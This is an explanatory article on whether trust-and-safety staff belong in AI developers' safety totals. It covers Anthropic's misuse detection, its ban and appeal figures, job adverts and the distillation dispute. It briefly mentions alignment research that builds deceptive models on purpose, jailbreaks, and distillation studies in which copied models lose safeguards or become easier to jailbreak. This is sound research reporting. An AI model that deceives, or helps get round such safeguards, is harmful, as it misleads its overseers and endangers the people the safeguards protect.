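# Trust-and-safety and misuse-prevention staff in AI developers' safety totals

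## What is a safety total, and why is trust and safety in dispute?

A safety total is a single figure for the people, money or computing power that an AI developer devotes to safety. Journalists and researchers use these figures to judge how seriously a company takes the risks of its own products. Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ several kinds of staff to keep those models from doing harm. Some are researchers who study how to make a model behave as its developer intends. Others are trust-and-safety staff, who write the rules that customers have to follow, look for customers who break them, and close accounts. Published totals differ widely, partly because there is no agreement on whether to include trust-and-safety staff.

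An imaginary developer with 2,000 employees shows how much can hang on that choice.

| Group at the imaginary developer | People |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers who work on making models behave as intended | 60 |
| Researchers who work on better defences against abuse | 20 |
| Engineers who build and run systems for detecting abuse | 40 |
| Policy writers, enforcement analysts and investigators | 120 |

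An observer who counts only the top row reports 60 people, or 3 percent of the staff, while one who counts all four rows reports 240, or 12 percent. Both figures are consistent with the same staff list, but the lower could support an article about neglect of safety and the higher a press release about commitment to it.

One such dispute arose in March 2026, when Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, of a "disturbing imbalance" between safety roles and the money that goes into making AI systems more powerful. The labs had declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the version of the column published in the Indian newspaper Mint, Glass.ai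 counted broadly, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws).

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but declined to give a better one. Anthropic said that safety ran through all its key teams and that the estimate missed many people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". That reply leaves open whether trust-and-safety staff count. Closing fraudsters' accounts reduces a risk from an AI product, but whether that is a risk "from advanced AI" depends on how one reads the phrase. Olson's own examples of safety work were aligning tools with human values, keeping them secure, and making sure they do not drive users into psychosis. Fraud investigation does not fit very neatly into any of these.

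### The kinds of work

*Trust and safety* is a term from internet companies. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's page *What We Do* applies it to the professionals who write and enforce standards for online behaviour and content. At an AI developer, it means setting rules for users of the service, finding violations and acting on them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has advertised for a fraud and scams analyst to build and run procedures for detecting such schemes on its products and to shape the policies against them. On an ordinary day, this analyst might review a cluster of accounts that all ask for letters from the same fictitious bank, then decide whether to warn, restrict, suspend or ban them.

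The rules that the analyst applies make up the *usage policy*, the developer's published statement of what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) names child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity among the areas its policy covers. The people who write the policy also test it. During the 2024 US election they worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an outside research group, to learn when Claude might give outdated voting information, and afterwards added a banner that pointed users to authoritative sources. (Nobody had misused anything in that case. The users were asking honest questions, and the trouble was that the answers might be stale.)

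*Misuse prevention* is broader than trust and safety. It covers all the measures that stop people from using a model to cause harm, including trust and safety and the technical safeguards it relies on. The most common of these safeguards is the classifier, an automated system that labels a prompt, an answer or an account as likely to break a rule. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its staff concluded from tests that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. They built new ways of detecting this and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of abuse. Misuse prevention also includes threat intelligence, the investigation of organised or skilled abusers. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators work out what the abuser was doing and how, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the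 accounts.

*Alignment research* is research on making models pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking that they do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which sorts three developers' published safety papers by topic, describes one branch in which researchers deliberately create a simple case of a deceptive model and then test whether a proposed safety technique works on it. This experiment studies a fault in the model and involves no abusive customer.

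*Safeguards research* lies between the two. It develops better technical defences against misuse, and a typical project would be to design a classifier that fewer jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions) can defeat. Anthropic has a team for this research, separate from the wider Safeguards organisation that builds the infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms in place and maintains the policies for users. But the research team's remit includes monitoring for misalignment as well as misuse. The same method might catch both a user who is assembling malware and a model that is acting against its instructions, so these researchers only partly fit either category when staff are sorted into "misuse" and "alignment".

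### Three separate questions

People arguing over the total tend to conflate whether trust-and-safety work is valuable, whether it is safety work, and whether it belongs in the same total as alignment research.

It is hard to deny that trust-and-safety work is valuable. An analyst who stops a gang from using a model to write to pensioners about their "frozen accounts" prevents immediate harm to people. But plenty of valuable work at an AI company is not safety work, and some of it consists of enforcing rules. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports the company's estimate that part of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, and adds that these customers probably include other AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. Someone who finds and bans such a lab is defending the business against imitators. The ban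 could also be justified on safety grounds, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it would be odd to treat that as the company's only or main reason.

Whether the work counts as *safety* work depends on which harms the word covers. Olson read it broadly enough to include damage to a user's mental health. Delaney and colleagues use "safe AI development" to mean building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, which is already broader than alignment. Under their definition, preventing help with a biological weapon clearly counts, but ordinary romance scams are too small in scale. One analyst's work could therefore count as safety work when that of a colleague using the same software does not.

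The name of a person's team does not settle whether they belong in a safety total. In remarks that appear in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running news report, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter listed the company's safety groups as the alignment team and teams for guardrails, for the written specification of how models should behave, and for investigations. In August 2026, Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* described a vacancy on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", whose core task was to shape how the company presents its technical safety work to outsiders. Whoever took that job would probably be included in a count by team but probably left out of a count based on the work people do.

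Even if trust-and-safety work is valuable and is safety work, it does not follow that it belongs in the same total as alignment research. Delaney and colleagues, for example, describe correcting risks from systems already in use, which is close to what trust-and-safety staff do, as a potentially valuable subject for research on reducing AI risks. But they leave it out of their count because they set out to measure something else.

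Adding the groups together also assumes that one more person in any of them is an equal gain. Suppose the imaginary developer's customer numbers grow quickly, and management doubles the 120 policy writers, analysts and investigators to 240 but hires no new alignment researchers. The broad total rises by half, from 240 to 360, and a reader who took it as a measure of work on controlling future models would see a large improvement where there had been none. If the company instead hired 120 alignment researchers, a reader worried about scams would see the same increase and would be just as wrong to feel reassured.

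Even a strict count of alignment researchers, with trust and safety left out, may well include people whose work mostly improves the product. Delaney and colleagues note that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capability research (work on making models more powerful or useful). Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. Researchers first developed it for safety, and it also makes models more helpful to paying customers. Anyone who wants to exclude trust and safety because it has commercial uses would need to explain why the same reason doesn't also rule out much of alignment research.

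### What the total is for

The right definition depends on what a reader wants to learn from the figure, because the groups do different things. Olson wanted to judge the labs' priorities by seeing whether their hiring matched what they said, and that requires specifying which priority is in question. Enforcement staff are central evidence on whether a company neglects the people its product harms today, but close to irrelevant to whether it is building systems it will not be able to control. Outsiders sometimes look at vacancies instead of staff, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has done with the leading companies' career pages. Epoch AI cautions that an advertisement shows a post a company hopes to fill, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or to none. This applies to safety roles as much as to any others.

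Comparing companies is harder because they have different customers. A developer with a free chatbot used by a huge public has many more scammers to deal with than one that sells to a few hundred businesses, and presumably needs more staff to do it. If the total includes trust and safety, the first company may look more safety-minded merely because it has more users. That could be a reason to leave these staff out of a comparison. It could equally be a reason to include them and divide their number by the number of users, if the aim is to learn how well each company polices its own service.

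When a company has promised to spend a certain amount on safety, the wording of the promise should decide which staff count. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how a lab might divide its computing power, brings together several commitments and proposals that sound alike but would count different staff. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote a fixed share of its computing power to superintelligence alignment, which means making sure that AI systems much more capable than people keep to their intended aims. A fraud team of any size would not count towards that pledge. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety *and ethical use*. Research on misuse might well qualify, but the day-to-day review of accounts is not obviously research and development. The AI Futures Project,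 a forecasting group, proposes a minimum share of computing power for "transparent safety research", which also leaves out operations. A single broad safety total would therefore not show whether a company had met any of the three.

Counting safety work also has a less public use. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies will do anyway. A single total is nearly useless for this, whatever it includes, because funders need to know which problems people are working on and which nobody is.

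Most of these purposes call for a share rather than a count, so someone must define both the numerator (the number of people who count as safety staff) and the denominator (the group they are compared with). Olson complained of an imbalance between safety and the effort to make systems more powerful, but her column compares safety staff with *all* employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If 800 of the imaginary developer's 2,000 employees do technical work, its 60 alignment researchers are 3 percent of the company and 7.5 percent of its technical staff. For a claim about what the company's technical people spend their time on, 7.5 percent is the better figure.

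Part-time safety work complicates the numerator. The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents, so that two people working half time count as one. If the 40 detection engineers spend half their hours on other products, they count as 20 full-time equivalents, and the broad total falls from 240 to 220. This is also the fairest way to treat Anthropic's objection that safety work goes on in all its key teams, because an engineer who spends one day in five on safety adds 0.2. But only the company could know how the engineer's time is divided, so an outsider working from LinkedIn profiles has to count the engineer as one or zero.

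Contracted reviewers, who check content or accounts for the developer but work for an outside firm, can change the figure more than any of this. Suppose the imaginary developer uses 300 full-time reviewers and counts them as safety staff alongside the original 240. The share is then 27 percent if the denominator stays at 2,000 employees, and about 23 percent if it also includes the reviewers, as it should.

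## How does an AI developer detect and act on misuse?

An AI developer detects misuse mainly with software and acts on it with both software and staff. Suppose somebody opens an account with Claude and asks for fifty versions of a text message telling bank customers that their accounts are frozen. *Building safeguards for Claude* and several other Anthropic pages describe the steps that would follow, and OpenAI has published some of its rules on suspensions and appeals. These sources make the order of events fairly clear but give much less detail on how many people do the work.

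### From a rule to an appeal

An AI developer has to write rules against misuse before it can enforce them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's app. It therefore still applies to a fraudster who uses, for example, a shop's customer-service assistant that runs on Claude.

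Policy staff on the Safeguards team write these rules. They consider five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy) and ask how likely and how widespread each would be. Anthropic describes this as a way to structure the discussion, with no formal grades. The staff write and test the policy long before the fraudster signs up. They need to write each rule only once, no matter how many accounts break it.

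Claude may refuse to write the fraudster's messages. Safeguards staff discuss how the model should behave with the teams that train it. When tests turn up harmful answers, those teams can adjust the system that scores Claude's answers during training, or change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. When Claude refuses, no employee has to act at that moment. A refusal on its own doesn't add to the ban figures, although it may be the step that protects the most people.

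But Claude might comply, particularly if the fraudster says the messages are for training bank staff. Classifiers provide a second check. At Anthropic, most of these are Claude models, either ordinary ones given written instructions or ones trained further for the task. Several run at once during a conversation, each set to detect a particular kind of violation. They process trillions of tokens (fragments of words), far more than any staff could read.

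Uploaded images go through a separate check for child sexual abuse material. Software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A case can also begin with a user's report. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system for such reports, alongside the automated detection, for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act.

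A flag from a classifier is weak evidence by itself, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Consider a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are attempts at fraud. If its classifier catches 90 percent of the fraud attempts and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations, it produces 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

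If a person spent five minutes on each of those flags, the service would need about 114 reviewers working eight hours a day, and they would spend most of that time reading innocent people's conversations. If engineers improved the classifier until it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in ten thousand, the total would drop to about 1,900 flags a day, which 20 reviewers could handle. Anyone measuring safety by the number of reviewers would see a steep decline, even though the service would catch as many fraudsters as before.

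Once a classifier flags the fraudster's conversation, software can change Claude's answers during that conversation, which Anthropic calls response steering. If the classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, for example, the system adds instructions to Claude's system prompt, and the fraudster may notice only that Claude has become less useful. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops Claude from answering at all.

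Human review is the least clearly described step. Anthropic says it combines automated systems with human review, but its description does not specify which flags a person sees or whether a person approves every ban. The number of staff needed depends heavily on how this review works. An analyst might read the fraudster's messages before anyone closes the account, or software might close a thousand accounts and an analyst might check twenty of them the next day.

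Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. A careful fraudster might ask for a polite message about a payment problem in one conversation, a login page in another, and a program that sends texts in bulk in a third. Each request has honest uses, but the three together look suspicious. To find such patterns in computer use and possible cyberattacks, Anthropic uses *hierarchical summarisation*, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of a problem with the whole account. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of what this can reveal.

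The developer then acts on the account, with anything from a warning to a ban. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds use by people under 18. Only the first ground clearly describes the fraudster's messages, and a 16-year-old who used Claude for chemistry homework could lose their account without having tried to harm anyone.

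OpenAI distinguishes closing an account from a temporary safety suspension, which limits access for a period. It gives separate guidance for suspensions over violence and over child sexual abuse material. A count of closed accounts would miss these suspensions, even though someone had to design them and may have to handle appeals.

A banned Claude user can log in with the closed account and fill in an appeal form, and Anthropic says its Safeguards team can then investigate further. OpenAI also takes appeals through a form. A widely shared Chinese article, republished by the technology site IT之家 as *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), collected complaints from software developers who had lost paid accounts. One said that Anthropic had rejected an appeal without naming the rule at issue, and that an automatic system had closed every message to the support address. The complaints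 are self-reported, and people whose appeals succeeded have less reason to write about them, but the complaints suggest that software may handle part of the appeals work too.

Anthropic also reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. When its investigators uncover an operation, it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves much to its staff's judgement. It is unclear whether a failed attempt at bank fraud would qualify.

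Police sometimes approach the company first. In its report on government requests for user data, Anthropic says it checks whether each request is legal, challenges overly broad ones, and normally notifies the user. Lawyers presumably do much of this work, and few people would think to count them in a safety total.

### Investigations that start from a group

Anthropic found the fraudster through a message. Threat intelligence investigators can instead start with a group or pattern of activity they suspect, then look for the accounts behind it.

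Investigators can find leads in several ways. Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden burst of activity, with normal account behavior. It also checks its own data against outside sources, including industry reports, and monitors the social media, messaging services and hacker forums where abusers might operate. Even if no classifier had flagged a message, an investigator might see a ready-made bank scam kit for sale on a forum, search for accounts that had produced the same text, and find the fraudster among the kit's buyers.

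Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its Threat Intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse and *distillation* (training a rival model on Claude's answers). The report is the latest in a series that includes a November 2025 report on an espionage campaign. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse, so the number of cases can't be used to estimate how common such operations are.

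One of these cases shows how much work can follow a ban. According to a summary of the report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *Anthropic, yapay zeka modellerinin bazı konvansiyonel silahların üretiminde kullanıldığını tespit etti* (2026), in June 2026 Anthropic identified an account whose user was building a surveillance platform to analyse and classify social media activity in Iran and the Gulf and to profile the people involved. Anthropic banned it, and its investigation concluded that a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or somebody acting for the company, had been running the account. Public sources suggested that the company was an intelligence vendor with Israeli and Singaporean roots. In the ban statistics, this account would count the same as a spam account that software removed in a second.

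In other cases a few organisations use many accounts. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it stopped seven Chinese laboratories from copying Claude's abilities. Between May and July 2026 the company found more than 151 million such exchanges from over 3,500 accounts that it classed as fraudulent, an average of roughly 43,000 per account. A reviewer who read a single exchange might see an ordinary programming question, and the evidence of copying would come from the volume of exchanges and the links between accounts.

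The two processes are connected, because Anthropic uses what its investigators learn to strengthen its safeguards. For example, three investigators might spend a month on a fraud ring and find that all its accounts share some technical feature. If engineers then built a check for that feature, software could close thousands of similar accounts without further work by the investigators, and it would be hard to say how many of those bans to credit to them.

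### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans in each half-year, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives those for early 2025. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) has the figures for late 2025, and the July edition (2026) has the latest ones. The two percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

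| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned bans as share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

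Anthropic's account bans fell by more than a third in early 2025, roughly doubled in the second half of that year, and then rose nearly eightfold to 11.4 million, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase or break down the bans by rule, so outsiders can't tell from the page how many of the accounts belonged to fraudsters and how many to people in unsupported countries.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting violators in August and September. The company disclosed this in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its planned stock market listing. The expansion cannot explain the 11.4 million bans, because they date from before July.

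Anthropic's description of the bans has also changed. In February and August 2025, it said it might act against users who violated its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people and companies may use Claude. The first two periods may therefore not be comparable with the last two.

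Anthropic may, however, have been counting bans for unsupported locations and terms-of-service violations all along, and only later described them in full. An earlier version of its help page, *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, already listed both as grounds for a ban. That version probably predates Anthropic's February 2025 figures, because it refers to a "Trust & Safety team", whereas the figures come with a reference to the Safeguards Team.

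The rules themselves became stricter in between. In September 2025, Anthropic announced tighter limits in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) and complained that companies from restricted regions such as China were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. None of this establishes what happened in 2026. The broader wording was already in use when the figure was 1.45 million, so the change of wording cannot explain the rise to 11.4 million.

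The overturn rate, like the number of bans, needs careful interpretation. It stayed between about 3 and 4 percent for three periods and then rose to 10.6 percent. Either more mistaken bans or a more lenient appeals process could have raised it. Anthropic also doesn't state whether the overturned bans all come from appeals made in the same half-year. If they don't, a backlog from one period could distort the next period's rate.

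We also can't use the 10.6 percent success rate of appeals to work out what share of all bans were mistakes. Applying it to all 11.4 million banned accounts would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans, but people who appeal probably aren't typical of people who are banned. A programmer who has lost months of work has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with twenty spare accounts. But some innocent users surely give up without appealing, and reviewers may wrongly reject others. We can say with confidence only that Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 0.4 percent of the number it imposed in the period.

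### What a ban count can and cannot measure

The number of bans is not enough to estimate the size of a trust-and-safety team, because software may make most of the decisions. Anthropic does not publish the share that software makes. If a person spent five minutes on each ban, 11.4 million bans would take 950,000 hours, or more than 900 people working 40 hours a week for the whole half-year.

Automation can greatly increase the number of bans without new staff. Suppose ten engineers maintain the automated checks on new accounts, and the system closes 100,000 accounts in six months. The engineers notice that nearly all the users of one supplier's disposable phone numbers are spammers, so they add a rule against those numbers. In the next six months, the system closes 800,000 accounts, still with ten engineers maintaining it.

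The number of bans can also fall because the engineers have done better work. Anthropic has defences that block the creation of fraudulent accounts. If the ten engineers move their new rule to the sign-up page, the spammers never get an account, and the ban count falls from 800,000 to perhaps 100,000 again even though the service is safer.

Appeals seem to be a better guide to staffing, since Anthropic assigns them to its Safeguards team. If each appeal takes ten minutes, the 398,000 appeals of early 2026 would require about 64 full-time staff, compared with about 8 for the 52,000 appeals of the previous half-year. But nobody outside the company knows how long an appeal actually takes, and the estimate could be several times too high if software rejects the simplest cases. It also covers only work on appeals, so it leaves out policy writers and threat investigators.

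Bans are no better as a measure of harm prevented, partly because one person can open many accounts. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as EconoTimes reported, that violators might return through replacement accounts. If Anthropic closes forty accounts and our fraudster replaces each one, the company can report forty bans, but the bank's customers may still receive nearly as many messages as before. Replacing an account takes the fraudster some time and perhaps requires buying a new phone number. That may eventually make the scheme unprofitable, but the number of bans doesn't show whether or when this happens.

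Many bans are only loosely connected to harm. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), which draws on the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, describes violations that include reselling access without permission and using Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, such as Russia. Anthropic's security argument for its regional limits is that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. That is a serious reason to refuse a defence contractor, but a much weaker reason to count a ban on a Moscow student as harm prevented, even if the ban follows the rules.

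The number of bans also depends on the size of the service. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts the company's quarterly revenue at $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a more than eightfold increase. Bans rose by a similar factor between the two half-years that contain those quarters. Revenue growth doesn't explain the jump, because free accounts bring in no revenue and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the banned accounts were free. But the number of bans can rise without the rate of bans rising. Calculating the rate requires the total number of accounts, which Anthropic doesn't give next to its ban figures.

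Any count of violations also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic's reports to NCMEC rose from 421 in late 2024 to 613, then 5,005, then 15,079 in early 2026. During the first two periods the company described only hash matching, which can find known images but not new ones. It later added classifiers, and it attributes 12,614 of the latest reports to hash matching and 2,018 to a classifier for new material, so the new classifier accounts for only a small part of the rise. The unit also changed, from pieces of content to reports submitted, and it is unclear from the figures how much of the remaining rise comes from more abusers, more users or better coverage.

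Finally, a ban count gives every account the same weight. The 3,500 accounts used to copy Claude would make up about 0.03 percent of 11.4 million bans, even though they produced 151 million exchanges. If Anthropic had missed all of them but banned 3,500 more spam accounts, its total would have been the same.

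## What kinds of work does a trust-and-safety team combine?

A trust-and-safety team combines at least five kinds of work: preventing severe misuse, preventing everyday harm to users and other people, stopping fraud and account abuse, protecting the company's own property and revenue, and meeting legal duties. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sorts the work this way, but their job adverts describe the duties in some detail.

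Job adverts are limited evidence because they show openings rather than existing staff, and list duties without the time each takes. They can also contain mistakes. The title and duties in Anthropic's *Enforcement Operations Lead* concern outside reviewers, regulators and copyright, but the introduction describes an analyst who tests models before and after launch. Anthropic advertised that analyst job separately, as *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations*, so somebody probably pasted in the wrong paragraph.

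### The five kinds of work in the adverts

The job closest to pure work on severe misuse is Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), which involves reviewing suspected cyberattacks and malware. It requires cybersecurity experience, and the analyst would pass new or very serious cases on to others. But not every case the analyst reviews will be severe. A teenager's program for stealing game passwords is also malware, and it may sit in the same queue as an attempt to break into a hospital's network.

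Everyday harm affects one or a few people at a time, although it can be terrible for them. Anthropic's user well-being team works on much of it. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being* lists child safety, mental health and age checks as part of the team's work, and its *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* lists human trafficking, sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) and harassment.

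Some harms could be either everyday or severe. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) describes a role that deals with influence operations, election interference and the surveillance of individuals. Surveillance could range from a man using Claude to track his former wife to a government using it to profile thousands of dissidents, which may do damage on a scale that some people would call severe.

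Staff who work on fraud and account abuse focus on who is using the service, often more than on what those users ask the model. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026), the analyst decides what proof of identity the company requests, when it requests it, and what evidence a user needs to regain access. The analyst also sets policy for difficult cases involving regional restrictions and resellers.

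OpenAI combines fraud work with several other duties. Its *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* belongs to the Trust, Safety & Risk Operations teams, though OpenAI lists the post under User Operations. The analyst handles urgent cases, which may involve content moderation, scams, privacy or regulators, and the team works around the clock. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes 4.2 full-time staff (168 hours in a week divided by 40). Such a team therefore needs part of its headcount to cover its hours, regardless of the amount of abuse.

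OpenAI says these teams safeguard its products, its users "and the company". Users and the company often have the same interests, for example when a criminal pays with a stolen card. But if somebody opens fifty accounts to collect free trials, only the company loses. Some people hired as OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* may mainly prepare for launches on partners' cloud services, which is even closer to ordinary business operations, and their portfolio "will change with company priorities".

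The clearest example of work that protects the company's property is Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement* job, posted on 24 March 2026. The person hired would run the company's enforcement against people who train competing models on Claude's answers.

Several of the adverts include legal duties. Anthropic's operations lead prepares enforcement data for regulators and oversees the systems for copyright enforcement. The copyrights presumably belong to authors, musicians and other outsiders, so the work would protect them as well as protecting Anthropic from lawsuits. The identity analyst has to set up appeals that meet the legal requirements for automated decisions. Those requirements exist largely to protect users, so this work could count as a legal duty or as protection from everyday harm.

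The table sorts eight of these adverts. The last column is an interpretation, because the companies don't use these categories.

| Advert | Main duties | Kinds of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Cyber Harm | Reviewing suspected cyberattacks, malware and hacking tools | Severe misuse; everyday harm |
| Anthropic, Integrity & Authenticity | Acting on influence operations, election interference, stalking and surveillance | Everyday harm; severe misuse in the largest cases |
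| Anthropic, User Well-Being | Managing work on child safety, mental health, exploitation and age checks | Everyday harm |
| Anthropic, Access Controls & Identity | Setting rules for identity checks, regional restrictions, resellers and appeals | Fraud and account abuse; property and revenue; legal duties |
| Anthropic, Frontier Abuse | Acting against those who train competing models on Claude | Property and revenue; severe misuse if copied models are dangerous |
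| Anthropic, Enforcement Operations | Managing outside reviewers, user reports, regulatory reporting and copyright | Everyday harm; legal duties |
| OpenAI, Global Safety Response | Resolving urgent cases of abuse, fraud, privacy and regulation | Everyday harm; fraud and account abuse; legal duties |
| OpenAI, User Safety & Risk | Investigating abuse and fraud, preparing launches and cloud partnerships | Everyday harm; fraud and account abuse; property and revenue |

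Only one of the eight rows contains a single kind of work, and even the age checks in that row may partly be a response to the law. Finer categories would split more of the rows.

Pay and job titles don't separate the kinds of work either. Anthropic's jobs in cyber harm, integrity and identity checks all have the same title (Safeguards Enforcement Analyst), department ("Safeguards (Trust & Safety)") and salary range ($285,000 to $330,000). An outsider with a complete list of departments, titles and salaries couldn't tell the person who reviews malware from the one who decides which identity documents to accept.

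The adverts also confirm that Anthropic uses contracted reviewers. The operations lead manages outside content-moderation firms. The identity analyst runs a queue of cases with contractors' help and checks the quality of reviews. Neither advert gives the number of contractors.

### Enforcement against copying

Action against competitors who train on Claude's answers is the hardest part of this work to classify, because Anthropic benefits from it directly but also defends it on safety grounds. The Frontier Abuse lead investigates these competitors, gathers evidence for formal action, and works with lawyers to describe breaches of Anthropic's terms and intellectual property. A background in "IP enforcement" or "competitive intelligence" is an advantage. In the job advert, Anthropic calls this copying a "category of harm" but doesn't explain why a copied model would be dangerous.

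The commercial reason is that distillation can give a competitor similar abilities much faster and more cheaply than developing them independently. The competitor can then charge less, and NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* notes that this could undercut Anthropic as it prepares to go public.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accepted that distillation itself is legitimate, since AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Its safety argument was that an unauthorised copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a model able to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks could become available without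 Claude's protections.

According to Anthropic, foreign labs could also build these abilities into military and surveillance systems, or release the copied model openly, in which case no government could control its spread. The company adds that copying weakens American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips and are meant to preserve the American lead.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic states that its safeguards "do not transfer" to models that unauthorised labs distil from Claude. It also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is because the model acquires general reasoning ability, which is useful for almost any task. The report doesn't describe the experiments behind this finding, so outsiders can't judge how large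 the effect was.

Many of Claude's protections are outside the model, in the classifiers that check conversations and the staff who close accounts. A lab that trains a copy on Claude's answers gets none of these protections and has to build its own. It is less certain whether the copy learns to refuse harmful requests as Claude does.

Independent experiments give Anthropic some support. In *DART* (2026), researchers trained a student model on a teacher's reasoning and found that the student learned to reason but did not acquire the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. They suggested that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge but lose implicit restraint, though they called this a hypothesis for further study.

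*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a similar loss. The researchers trained three small models on a teacher model's responses to make the small models more resistant to jailbreaks, but the training made them easier to jailbreak. After the researchers cleaned the training data, two of the three became safer than before, while the third still became somewhat less safe. Losing safeguards therefore seems to be a real but not inevitable risk of distillation, at least for small models. A competitor that cared about safety could probably repair much of the damage.

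Sokhansanj (2026) gives the fullest reply to Anthropic in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. He agrees that AI companies should stop people who get access with false identities, but he rejects the description of distillation as theft. The copier gets only the kind of answers any customer could get, never the model's code or its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). He also argues that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to harmful abilities or whether it removes safeguards, and he wants a US government body to study both questions. He thinks that until then, new rights over a model's answers would protect AI companies more than the public.

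Some of his evidence has become dated since July. He pointed out that Anthropic had linked only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's models were among China's most powerful, which suggested that copying might not matter much. In September, Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek's models were already strong by then, so the new figure weakens his example without refuting it.

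Sokhansanj also wrote that the legal case would be different if copiers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, and that there was no evidence they could. Anthropic now claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek did extract such reasoning from Claude. If true, this strengthens Anthropic's claim to have lost a trade secret, but it does little to show that the copies are dangerous, so it makes the enforcement look more like the protection of property.

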